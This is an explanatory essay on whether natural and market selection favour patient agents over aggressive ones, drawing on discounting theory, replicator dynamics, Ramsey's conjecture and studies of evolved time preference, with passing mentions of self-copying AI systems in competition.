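# Does evolutionary selection favour patience over aggressive competition in the long run?

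## What would it mean for selection to favour patience?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common because their bearers leave more descendants. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 to explain how living things change. Economists, philosophers and writers on the far future have since applied the idea to other things that multiply at unequal rates: firms, fortunes, customs and, lately, computer programs. This raises the question of what sort of agent would remain if selection ran long enough.

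The more common view is that competition rewards power, scruples and comforts reduce power, and so agents who drop them displace everyone else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets out this expectation in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, but warns that its terms are vague. His hardest case is agents with "locust-like" values, who seek only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, finds a version of the worry in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*: AI systems that rapidly copy themselves end up in Malthusian competition, where the population grows until resources are scarce, and values that do not help their holders to multiply disappear. The researcher Paul Christiano took the opposite view in 2013. He wrote, "What natural selection selects for is patience",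 arguing that those who care most about the distant future will do most to shape it.

These two answers look like flat contradictories. Whether they are depends on what "patience" and "aggression" mean, and each word covers several things.

### Patience and aggression

In economics, to be patient is to have a low discount rate, the rate at which a reward's value falls with delay. The discount factor is the fraction of value left after one period, so a rate of 5% a year gives a factor of 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, write a trader's discount factor as β and multiply the satisfaction she expects t periods from now by β^t, so small differences compound. At 5% a year, a reward of 100 due in a century is worth less than 1 today; at 1%, it is worth 37. An agent who discounts at 1% can be patient over a career but still very impatient over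 a thousand years, because she values a reward due then at about 1/21,000 of its size.

Researchers infer discount rates from choices. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) stress that researchers must separate the discount rate from other reasons for wanting a reward sooner. For example, someone who takes 100 today over 200 next year because she doubts the payer will still be in business has not shown a high discount rate. Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the difficulty. Stevens (2010) notes that researchers describe choices between sooner and later rewards as matters of self-control, impulsivity, delayed gratification or patience.

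Ecologists mean something else by a prudent predator. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* defines it as a consumer that feeds fast enough to sustain its population but not so fast that overexploitation threatens the population's survival. Mutation and selection can produce this restraint in an animal without foresight.

Patience can also mean waiting in a contest. In the game theorists call the war of attrition, two rivals each lose more the longer they hold out, and the prize goes to whichever stays longer. A low discount rate may help a contestant hold out, but so may a full stomach or anything else that reduces what it loses by waiting.

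Aggression also takes two forms. One is taking resources from rivals by force, and the other is consuming a shared resource so fast that rivals go without, which may involve no contact between them. Overfishing is the standard example of the second. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* describes it as a problem where restraint works only if everyone else behaves similarly. Patience leads to restraint only where the patient party keeps what it saves, so a fisher with a very low discount rate may still fish as hard as anyone. She would leave fish to breed if she alone owned the lake, because she would catch their offspring later, but on an open lake somebody else would catch the fish she left.

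Rivals with a low discount rate can also choose to fight. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two rivals who contest a prize worth 100 in every round. Neither can trust the other to disarm, so each spends 30 a round on arms. If they settle, they split the prize and each clears 20 a round for as long as the game lasts. If either attacks, the fight destroys 30 of that round's prize and the winner is random. The winner takes the remaining 70, which leaves 40 after the cost of arms. The loser drops out for good, so the winner no longer needs arms and collects the full 100 in every later round.

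When the game has only one round, settling gives each side 20 and fighting gives each side 5 on average. If the game instead has a 0.75 chance of continuing after each round, it lasts four rounds on average, and settling is worth 80 to each side. Fighting is then worth 155 on average, since the winner can expect 340 and the loser −30. Fighting becomes the better choice on average once the chance of continuing exceeds one third. For risk-neutral players, this chance is mathematically equivalent to a discount factor, so rivals settle if they care little about later rounds and attack if they care a lot, because destroying the other side now removes the need to arm later.

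McBride and Skaperdas had 72 students in Los Angeles play the game. The students chose conflict 27% of the time when the game could not continue, 63% at a continuation probability of 0.5 and 66% at 0.75 (the difference between the last two is not statistically significant). The experiment varied the length of the future but not the students' own discount rates, so it is evidence about how people respond to a longer future, not about whether patient people are more violent. The result also depends heavily on the loser's elimination, because once the loser is gone, nobody can punish the attacker, and the threat of punishment sustains peace in most models of repeated dealings.

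*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents a model of conflict in which waste rises with the value that agents place on the future. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* discusses a different mechanism, in which a declining power has more reason to fight at once the more it values the future. So evidence that selection lowers discount rates would not by itself be evidence that selection produces peaceable agents.

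### What selection needs

The most cited statement of the conditions for natural selection is in *The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970). Members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in this success. Lewontin pointed out that these conditions allow any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural transmission. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) observes that writers use such summaries to apply evolutionary ideas to new domains because they are so general.

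Selection does not require scarcity either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster takes a growing share of the population, although neither strain deprives the other of anything. A type can therefore win under selection without aggression of either kind. Carlsmith's rough picture of competition is narrower than selection because it includes some scarcity and a zero-sum element.

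For selection to favour patience, discount rates must vary, affect growth, and pass from parent to offspring, from founder to successor, or from one version of a program to the next. They must affect growth because selection acts on what agents value only through what they do. A squirrel that buries nuts by reflex survives the winter as well as one that buries them because it cares about the future.

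Biologists call success in this sense fitness. According to *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright defined it as the expected number of an individual's offspring that reach adulthood. To compare genes with fortunes, we need a broader measure, and we can use the growth rate of a type's numbers or share.

The fitness of a trait often depends on how common it is, which is called frequency-dependent selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes the classic case, R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. When females are in surplus, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons gain more grandchildren. Sons then become more common and the advantage fades. This complicates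 the question of what selection "favours", because a trait may spread while it is rare and stop spreading once it is common. Other traits may persist when everyone has them but never spread from a few carriers, as might be true of restraint in an open fishery.

Game theorists have a test for holding ground. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Write π(a | b) for the payoff to strategy a against strategy b. Then σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative μ, one of two things is true:

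- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so that the invader does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so that the invader ties with the residents but does worse when it meets its own kind.

Suppose two A players earn 2 each when they meet, and players in every other pairing earn 1 each. A lone A in a population of B players earns 1, the same as everyone else, so selection does not remove it. If a second A appears and the two meet, they earn 2 each and A spreads. B is therefore not evolutionarily stable, even though a B player among other B players gains nothing by switching to A. In the hawk-dove game, the standard model of fighting over a resource, the stable strategy is a mixture. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy, and in contests of that kind there is no fixed answer to which type selection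 favours.

### How fast an advantage tells

To say how quickly a type spreads one needs a rule of motion. The usual one is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. Let each type i grow at rate fᵢ, its fitness, and let xᵢ be its share of the population. The whole population grows at the average rate f̄, weighted by shares. A type's share then rises or falls according to the gap between its own growth and the average:

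dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

With two types and a constant gap s between their growth rates, this becomes dx/dt = s·x(1 − x), where x is the share of the faster-growing type. The odds x/(1 − x) then grow by a factor of e^(st) in t steps.

Suppose a patient type starts at 1% of the population and grows faster than the rest by 0.1 per step. Its odds start at 1 to 99, and their natural logarithm rises by 0.1 per step. Reaching 5% means odds of 1 to 19, about 5.2 times higher, which takes about 16.5 steps because ln 5.2 is about 1.65. Reaching 50% means even odds, 99 times the starting value, which takes about 46 steps because ln 99 is about 4.6. Reaching 99% takes another 46. An observer who stopped after step 16 would see the patient type at about 5% and could easily conclude that selection favoured impatience.

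Real advantages vary widely. Lewontin cites a gene in the evening primrose, *Oenothera*, whose pollen beats the alternative by 2.7 to 1, enough to cut the losing gene's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations if nothing opposes it. That is an advantage of about 1 per generation, ten times the one in the example. With an advantage of 0.001, a type would need about 4,600 steps to grow from 1% to half of the population, or 115,000 years if each step is a 25-year human generation.

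### What "in the long run" assumes

A claim about the long run therefore needs to specify a time horizon. A type that starts at 1% would hold about 36% after a thousand years with a gap of 0.1 per generation, but barely more than 1% with a gap of 0.001. If a claim that selection favours patience "eventually" gives neither the gap nor the date, no observation could count against it.

The advantage must also last. In experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group, described by Lewontin, a mutant RNA molecule doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of a chemical inhibitor, while the original type took 4.1 minutes. Under the replicator equation, those rates take the mutant from 1% to half of the population in about 26 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant would have stayed at 1%. A reversal is worse than a pause because it undoes earlier gains. If the patient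 type in the worked example has its 0.1 advantage for 46 steps and then an equal disadvantage for 46, it ends where it began.

The competition also has to continue. After 20 steps, the faster-growing type in the example still has only 7% of the population. If the other 93% use their numbers at that point to shut it out permanently, its growth rate no longer matters. This would be lock-in, a state in which competition can no longer displace some values or institutions. Accidents can also end the process. Roca and colleagues list the assumptions behind the replicator equation: an infinite population, no mutation, and an equal chance for everyone of meeting anyone. In an infinite population, no type ever dies out completely, but in a population of a hundred, a type at 1% is a single individual, and one fatal accident can eliminate it.

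What it means for selection to favour patience also depends on what is being selected. Selection can act on genes, firms, fortunes, cultures or software, which multiply in different ways. An investor who waits collects the return herself, whereas an animal that delays breeding may die before it can breed. Blume and Easley call their market models "distinctly not biological", because wealth moves between traders and nothing in a market corresponds well to a gene. They also scorn economists who use the replicator equation for social learning "simply because it is there".

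Even within economics, the answer can depend on whether the unit is the firm or its owners. Blume and Easley report a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that serve their owners best, by maximising expected discounted dividends, almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving indefinitely.

Selection can also act in opposite directions at two levels at once. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* that crowds out its normal counterpart inside the cell, yet kills any fungus that carries only the mutant. Selection therefore favours the mutant within a fungus but the normal particle between fungi. A habit of grabbing could similarly help a manager rise to the top of a firm and then ruin the firm.

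## Do the most patient investors end up owning everything?

The case for patience is strongest among investors, because an investor who waits collects the return and can reinvest it. At the end of a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. In equilibrium, he wrote, society would split into two classes, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

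Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, point out that Ramsey's argument applies only to an economy that has already stopped changing. It shows that a society where the most patient own everything could stay that way, but not that any society would become one.

### How the interest rate removes the impatient

A family gains by saving if the interest rate is higher than its discount rate. At 4% interest, 100 saved today becomes 104 next year. A family that discounts at 1% values that 104 at about 103 today, so it cuts its spending now to spend more later. A family that discounts at 6% values it at about 98, so it sells assets to spend more than its income.

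As savers build up capital, each extra machine or building adds less to output than the one before, so the interest rate falls. Families stop saving one by one as it drops below their discount rates. The interest rate settles at the lowest discount rate in the economy. At that rate, the most patient family is content to keep what it has, while everyone else would rather spend.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, made this precise for households that cannot borrow. According to Mitra and Sorger, he proved that such an economy has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes exactly its wages. "Subsistence" here means living without savings, which may be comfortable if wages are high. In 1982, Truman Bewley proved that when households can borrow, all but the most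 patient consume nothing after some finite time, because they have already spent everything they will ever earn.

Mitra and Sorger proved the stronger claim about how an economy reaches the steady state. Their model has a fixed number of households, which live forever, foresee all future prices and are too small to influence them. One household is more patient than the others, meaning that it has the lowest discount rate. From some date on, that household owns all the capital, however it was distributed at the start. Hayashi (2020) notes that the outcome does not depend on who earns most either. The most patient household can even start with no capital, because it can save from its wages.

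Time is continuous in this model, as in Ramsey's. The result can fail if time is divided into separate periods. Becker and Ciprian Foias showed in 1987 that every household except the most patient must repeatedly run out of capital in that case, but may rebuild its holdings in between. In *On Ramsey equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) constructed an economy in which even the most patient household runs out infinitely often. They also found a condition on how output depends on capital that restores the original result. But real households receive wages monthly and review their savings only occasionally, so a theorem that needs continuous adjustment is a less reliable guide to their behaviour than it first appears.

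### How long the process takes

Mitra and Sorger prove that the date is finite, but it could still be very distant. Suppose, for example, that two families live on the returns from their wealth and have logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Every year, each family spends a share of its wealth equal to its discount rate. If the discount rates are 1% and 3%, the patient family's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than the other's, whatever the interest rate.

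Wealth shares here follow the replicator equation with a growth-rate gap of 0.02 a year. A patient family that starts with 1% of all wealth therefore owns half after about 230 years (ln 99 divided by 0.02) and 99% after another 230.

The interest rate falls slowly for most of this time. If the economy's total output is constant, the rate is the average of the two discount rates, weighted by each family's consumption. The rate starts just under 3%. When the patient family owns half of the wealth, it does only a quarter of the spending, so the rate is 2.5%. By the time it owns 99%, the rate is about 1.06%.

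Patient people also give up a lot of spending in their own lifetimes. If the two families start with equal fortunes, the patient one at first spends a third as much as the other. Its spending takes 55 years to catch up, and the founder of the fortune would probably die before then.

Mitra and Sorger's theorem also applies when one family discounts at 1.00% and its rival at 1.01%, but the more patient family would then take about 46,000 years to go from 1% of wealth to half.

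### When accuracy beats patience

Ramsey's families know what their savings will earn. Real investors have to guess, so what they believe also affects how their wealth grows.

In 1992, Blume and Easley modelled investors who follow fixed rules for how much to save and what to buy. They showed that, whatever her reasons for saving, one investor eventually controls all the wealth if she alone both saves at the highest rate in the market and places bets that match the true probabilities (a strategy related to gamblers' Kelly rule).

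Blume and Easley's later paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), derives saving and betting from investors' preferences. It assumes complete markets, in which investors can trade claims on every possible event, and finds that discount factors and beliefs alone then determine who survives. An investor's attitude to risk makes no difference in the long run, as long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds.

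Beliefs matter so much because investors trade across possible futures. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe investors who each give up consumption in futures they consider impossible in exchange for more in the futures they expect. If only one of them has correct beliefs, only she holds claims to consumption in the future that occurs.

The survival index combines the two factors. When the same random event repeats independently in every period, the index of investor i is

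ln βᵢ − Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qᵢₖ)

where βᵢ is her discount factor, pₖ is the true probability of outcome k, and qᵢₖ is the probability that she gives it. The sum is called the relative entropy of her beliefs from the truth. It is zero if she is right and rises as her beliefs get worse. An investor whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes, meaning that her consumption tends to zero.

Suppose two investors bet repeatedly on a fair coin. A has a discount factor of 0.99 but believes that heads comes up 60% of the time. B has a discount factor of 0.98 and knows that the coin is fair. A's error lowers her index by 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. Since ln 0.99 is about −0.010, her index is about −0.030. B's index is ln 0.98, or about −0.020. A vanishes because her index is lower, even though she is more patient.

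With logarithmic utility, each investor saves a share of her wealth equal to her discount factor and divides her savings between heads and tails according to her beliefs. Heads multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by (0.99 × 0.6)/(0.98 × 0.5), or about 1.21, and tails multiplies it by about 0.81. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, and one of each leaves A about 2% worse off relative to B.

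A could not survive by becoming more patient. Even with a discount factor of 1, her index would be about −0.0204, slightly below B's −0.0202. But if she believed that heads comes up 55% of the time, her error would lower her index by only about 0.005, and she would eventually take everything from B. Prices would then permanently reflect her mistake. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, note that patience can compensate for incorrect beliefs, so a market need not converge on the most accurate beliefs held in it.

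### What else has to hold

The survival index can also predict the wrong winner if the economy grows. Blume and Easley explain that the winner then depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. Economists measure this with θ, which equals 1 for logarithmic utility and is higher for people who lose interest faster. If the interest rate is r, the consumption of a family with discount rate ρ grows at (r − ρ)/θ a year.

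Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year. One family has a discount rate of 1% and a θ of 2, so it needs an interest rate of 5% for its consumption to keep pace with the economy. Another has a discount rate of 2% and a θ of 1, so it needs only 4%. In the long run, the interest rate settles at 4%. The more patient family's consumption then grows at only 1.5% a year, and its share shrinks towards zero. It cares more about the future than its rival does, but it expects to be rich by then and to have little use for extra money. This exception is hard to ignore because most modern economies grow.

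Markets are not complete either, and Blume and Easley give an example in which this lets a misinformed investor overtake a better-informed one. Two investors have the same discount factor and start with equal wealth. The only asset on sale will double whatever they put into it. One of them knows this, but the other believes that it will triple her money, so she saves more, as a more patient investor would. By the tenth period, the investor with correct beliefs has only about 2.5% of the pair's wealth. This result depends on the investors' tastes, since with logarithmic utility both would save the same share whatever return they expected. In a similar example with complete markets, the accurate investor could bet against the optimist, whose share of the wealth would then shrink towards zero.

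Patient investors can also lose in such markets. Blume and Easley report a model by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which investors can hold only money and one risky asset. In one case, the market drives out an investor who has correct beliefs and is not very impatient.

These models also assume that wealth changes hands only by trade, never by theft or conquest, and that people want wealth only for what it will buy. In *A note on Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology*, Tsukahara considers households that also value wealth for its own sake. In this model, the most impatient household can end up owning all the capital if capital is not very productive.

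The assumption that families live forever may be the least realistic of all. It requires every heir over 230 years, or about nine generations, to be as patient as the founder. Over 25 years, the patient family in the earlier example gains about 65% on its rival. If its next heir discounts at 3% and the rival's heir at 1%, the family loses all of that gain over the next 25 years. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models a population in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose discount rates are random. Patient people are richer on average, but they never own everything. Because these heirs inherit the fortune but not the patience that built it, patience is not heritable in Lewontin's sense, and selection cannot increase it over generations.

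Ramsey also considered people who take no interest in their heirs and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people still own more during their lives, but the two classes never form because each generation starts work with no capital.

New arrivals can have a similar effect. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add a stream of newcomers who own nothing and whose interests existing families ignore. The most patient may still end up owning all the capital, as Ramsey expected, or less patient people may keep some of it permanently. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

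Subsidising capital would spread its ownership, probably because less patient families save only if the return exceeds their discount rates, and a subsidy raises the return. Public debt has a similar effect, because the government competes with firms for savings when it borrows, which pushes up the interest rate. Ordinary fiscal policy could therefore prevent the outcome Ramsey predicted, even if nobody adopted it for that purpose.

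### Patience and wealth in the data

Testing whether patient people become richer requires a measure of patience that isn't derived from their wealth. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues had a large sample of middle-aged Danes make choices with real money at stake, and used those choices to infer how heavily each person discounted the future. They then linked the results to administrative records of each person's wealth.

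Epper and colleagues found that more patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution. The association was stable over time and appeared among both richer and poorer people. It remained large after the researchers controlled for education, school grades, income over the life cycle, attitudes to risk, and initial and parental wealth.

Wealth may make people patient, rather than the other way round. Someone who is behind on her rent may take a smaller payment today whatever her discount rate, and an experimenter would record her as impatient. Epper and colleagues therefore controlled for limits on people's ability to borrow. *Patient people are wealthier*, a summary from the University of Copenhagen, reports that the association also holds for a survey measure of patience taken about three decades earlier, when the participants were about twenty. The wealth they built up in middle age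 cannot have caused those earlier answers. An upbringing that encouraged both patience and good financial habits could still explain part of the link, since controls for parental wealth and school grades capture only some of what parents pass on.

The researchers think patience leads to wealth mainly through saving, which is the first step in Ramsey's argument. The study does not test his last step, because it follows people for only part of one lifetime and the transfer of wealth in the worked example takes centuries. Denmark also has the taxes, public debt and newcomers that could stop the process before it finished.

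If Ramsey's mechanism also works between countries, patient nations should lend to impatient ones and gradually acquire claims on them. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances and the external wealth of nations* tests this with large international surveys. Countries with more patient people tend to run persistent current account surpluses. They earn more from the rest of the world than they spend there, and so accumulate foreign assets. The pattern appears within the euro area as well as worldwide.

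This evidence is weaker than the Danish study's, because countries differ in many more ways than neighbours do. The measures of patience are also less direct. The Global Preference Survey, for example, asked representative samples in 76 countries to choose between hypothetical payments of money now and more money later. Where banks fail or governments seize savings, people may choose the money now out of distrust. These conditions also discourage saving, so people in a country could give impatient answers and own few foreign assets without either causing the other.

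## Why has natural selection left animals and people impatient?

People and other animals are impatient. This is puzzling if wealth moves towards the patient, because evolution has had far longer to favour patience. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future at about 33% a year on average. At that rate, 100 due in ten years is worth about 6 today. Economists who model whole economies typically use a lower rate of about 5%, but that still implies impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, note that pigeons, rats and monkeys also tend to choose a small reward now over a larger one later, even when waiting would get them more food overall.

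An animal that waits for a reward may die before getting it, and waiting puts it at an even greater disadvantage if its rivals are multiplying in the meantime.

### The cost of a late birth

Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, show how selection sets a discount rate in a simple case. An organism always reaches age one, reaches age two with probability p, and then dies. It has a fixed stock of resources I. It spends x of this on offspring at age one and keeps the rest for age two, and its offspring inherit the same rule. If spending x produces u(x) offspring, the type's numbers eventually grow by a constant factor λ in each period, where

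λ² = λ·u(x) + p·u(I − x)

The type with the highest λ takes over the population. Robson and colleagues prove that this type acts as if it were maximising u(x) + (p/λ)·u(I − x), so an offspring next year counts for p/λ of an offspring now. Its discount rate is the mortality rate plus the population growth rate. If 2% of adults die each year and the population grows by 1%, p/λ is 0.98/1.01, or about 0.97, and the discount rate is about 3%.

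Mortality matters because a parent who waits to reproduce may die first. Population growth matters because an offspring born now can have offspring of its own before a later one is born. Robson and Samuelson (2008) explain in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* that a parent who delays a birth falls behind a population that is growing in the meantime.

Suppose half of all animals survive from age one to age two. Early breeders have 1.2 offspring each at age one and none later, so their numbers grow by 20% a period. Late breeders have 2.5 each at age two if they live that long, so they average 1.25 over a lifetime, slightly more than early breeders. But their generations take twice as long, so their numbers grow by only about 12% a period, and their share of the population shrinks towards zero. To keep up, late breeders that survive to age two would need 2.88 offspring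 each.

An animal with a discount rate of zero would breed late in this example, because 1.25 is more than 1.2, and selection would remove it. Selection therefore fits discount rates to the hazards an organism faces and the speed at which its rivals multiply, rather than pushing the rates as low as possible. Christiano's claim that selection favours patience holds for such organisms only down to the fitted rate, below which they are too patient.

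Differences between species are consistent with this. Predators kill fewer birds than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. Robson and colleagues point out that birds also invest more in maintaining their bodies, and may live even longer than lower predation alone would explain. Male birds often help to raise the young, which is rare among ground-dwelling mammals. Birds and mammals differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

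### Why a child might count for half

In 1990, the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart used this reasoning to make a prediction about interest rates. If two choices leave an organism with the same fitness, selection favours neither, so an evolved organism should be indifferent between them. The rate at which people are willing to trade present for future consumption should then equal the rate at which the trade leaves their fitness unchanged. People borrow and lend until the interest rate matches their preferences, so the interest rate should also equal this fitness-preserving rate.

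Hansson and Stuart assumed that children are genetically identical to their parents. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers assumed sexual reproduction instead. He considered a mother who can either use some resources now or invest them for her daughter, who would receive the return one generation later, at the age her mother is now. Each would have the same number of childbearing years left when she benefited, so a given improvement in survival would be worth as much to the daughter as to the mother.

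However, the daughter has only a one-half chance of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's. A gene that disposes mothers to invest therefore breaks even only if the investment doubles in a generation. If T is the length of a generation and ρ is the population growth rate, the interest rate i must satisfy

i = (ln 2)/T + ρ

Rogers took the generation length, T, to be 28.9 years, from records of Taiwan in 1906, and the population growth rate, ρ, to be about zero, because human numbers grew very slowly for most of history. These values give a rate of 2.4% a year. The rate is the same over two generations, because a grandchild carries a quarter of a person's genes but the investment has twice as long to grow.

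Rogers also worked out how the rate should vary with age when the benefit may go to either the investor or a descendant. He predicted that a woman of 20 should discount at 5.9% a year over the next five years but at 0.7% between the ages of 35 and 40. At 20, she should value a benefit due at 40 at about half what it would be worth to her immediately. Her rate is high at first because she is at her most fertile, so survival now protects more future births than survival later. Changing life expectancy from 20 years to 80 made little difference, because a population of constant size with high mortality must also have high fertility, which raises the value of being alive later.

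The figure of about 2% is close to long-term real interest rates, and economists have often cited it. But Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, argue that the figure does not follow from his premises. A woman who gives birth at 20 would need her investment to double in 20 years, a return of 3.5% a year, while one who gives birth at 30 would need it to double in 30 years, a return of 2.3% a year. No single interest rate can satisfy both, so many mothers would not be at the balance point that Rogers's equation describes.

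Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers values all children equally, even though a daughter who inherits savings is more likely to survive than one who does not. When they included this difference in an example, parents saved more than Rogers's method predicted.

Sexual reproduction could even make people more patient. In the later model by Robson and colleagues, adults divide resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Because a newborn counts for only half as much, adults spend more on themselves and live longer, which gives them more reason to wait. A newborn does count for half, but how this affects discount rates depends on what parents can do with their resources. So the match between 2% and actual interest rates is weak evidence that Rogers found the cause of impatience.

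### Reproduction without sex

For an organism that reproduces asexually, the one-half becomes one and the term (ln 2)/T disappears from Rogers's equation, leaving only population growth, as in Hansson and Stuart's model. If the population is constant, an asexual parent should value a benefit to a descendant a century from now as much as the same benefit to itself today, while a sexual parent in Rogers's model would value it at about one eleventh as much.

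Robson and Szentes point out that the comparison leaves out death, since Rogers assumes that the recipient will be alive to collect. Growiec and Prettner examine when that assumption is reasonable. In their model, a lineage of constant size replaces everyone who dies, so individual deaths are no reason to discount the future, but the risk that the whole species will go extinct is. Under sexual reproduction, births offset deaths less fully because each birth restores only about half of the genome that a death removes.

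An interest rate equal to the population growth rate corresponds to the "golden rule" of saving, which gives every generation the highest consumption it can sustain. Collins, in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that developed Western countries save much less than the rule requires. People are therefore less patient than they would be if children were copies of their parents and nothing else mattered.

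In *Evolved Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) used this difference to make a forecast. As people find ways of passing on information other than sexual reproduction, he expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to win, leaving a future of "very patient" agents. He wrote this in a short message to a mailing list and did not model the transition. (He credited the factor of two to Hansson and Stuart, whereas Rogers claims it as his own addition.) Software that copies itself whole would meet Hanson's condition, but it would still have reason to discount for the risk of deletion and for the growth of its rivals.

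### When to stop waiting

Even with a low discount rate, an organism gains by waiting only if the reward is growing fast enough. Tannira and Bettencourt offer a rule for animals, savers and machine-learning systems: wait while the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, and collect it when the two rates are equal.

In their main example, a reward grows by the same amount in each unit of time, and the agent discounts at 5%. At time 5, waiting one more unit adds 20% to the reward, well above the discount rate, so the agent should wait. At time 20, it adds 5%, equal to the discount rate, so the agent should collect. If the reward equals the time waited, its discounted value is about 6.1 at time 10, 7.4 at time 20 and 6.7 at time 30. At a discount rate of 10%, the best time to collect would be 10.

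An agent that follows this rule can look inconsistent. At time 15, it will wait five more units, because the reward will grow by a third, which more than makes up for discounting. At time 20, it will refuse the same five-unit delay. Its discount rate has not changed, but an experimenter who offered only these two choices might conclude that it had become impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that many measured discount rates are flawed in this way, because slow growth in a reward produces the same choices as steep discounting. Food that spoils, for instance, should look more steeply discounted than money.

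The rule also explains why many animals delay breeding. A larger animal can often have more young, so selection favours further growth while the rate at which fertility increases exceeds the sum of the mortality and population growth rates. In one standard model of growth, adult size depends on the sum of mortality, population growth and the energy needed to maintain the body. If that sum rises by 10%, the best adult size falls by almost a third.

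Humans are an extreme example of waiting for a later reward. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare how much food hunter-gatherers and wild chimpanzees produce and eat at each age. Young chimpanzees get little from adults except their mother's milk. Human children eat more than they produce for many years while they learn skills, and as adults they produce a large surplus. If humans died at the rate chimpanzees do, too few would live long enough for that surplus to make up for the childhood deficit.

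### Why mortality is not enough

The theory explains why creatures discount the future, but predicts rates far too low. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers ranges from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty. Population growth adds almost nothing to the predicted rate, because even a tiny average growth rate over two million years would have produced an impossible number of people. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals.

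The gap is especially obvious over short delays. If a pigeon took one grain now rather than two in ten seconds only because it might die while waiting, it would have to expect to live less than 15 seconds.

Much of this impatience probably evolved because an animal that waits for one meal cannot look for another. If it can find one item of food a minute elsewhere, then two items now are better than three in two minutes, because it can take the two and find two more in that time. Experimenters often remove such alternatives, but the animal may still follow a rule that works in the wild. Tannira and Bettencourt cite the biologist David Stephens and colleagues, who argue that impulsive rules can benefit animals foraging in nature even without any discounting.

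This does less to explain why people discount over years. For that, Robson and Samuelson propose aggregate risk, meaning dangers such as epidemics and droughts that strike everyone at once. If such dangers affect all ages equally, they do not change how far a parent falls behind by delaying a birth. That loss depends on how fast the population would grow if nobody died. Since the actual population hardly grew, that growth rate must have been high enough to make up for every death, including those in rare disasters.

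Robson and Robalino illustrate this with birth rates based on the Ache, a people of Paraguay. If women had 0.15 daughters a year from age 15 to 45 and nobody died before then, the population would grow by 5.5% a year, so this is also the discount rate. Ordinary deaths offset about 2 percentage points of that growth. A 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed 97% of people would offset the rest. This risk adds only about 1 point to a person's average yearly chance of death but reduces long-run growth by 3.5 points, because the population takes so long to recover.

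The explanation is ingenious, but it requires many disasters, since a 1% yearly chance of near-extinction means one per century on average. Robson and Robalino suggest that the geological record could miss such events, and cite genetic evidence that the population of humanity's ancestors fell from about 100,000 to 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. A single collapse is not evidence that they happened every century. The explanation would also work with milder disasters, such as a 5% yearly chance of losing half the population, and these seem more plausible.

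Even then, the model reaches only 5.5%, far below the 33% found in experiments. Robson and Robalino doubt that the experimental figures reflect how people behave outside the laboratory, and suspect they are partly a result of people struggling to think through the choices. If so, the gap between the model and everyday behaviour is smaller than this comparison implies.

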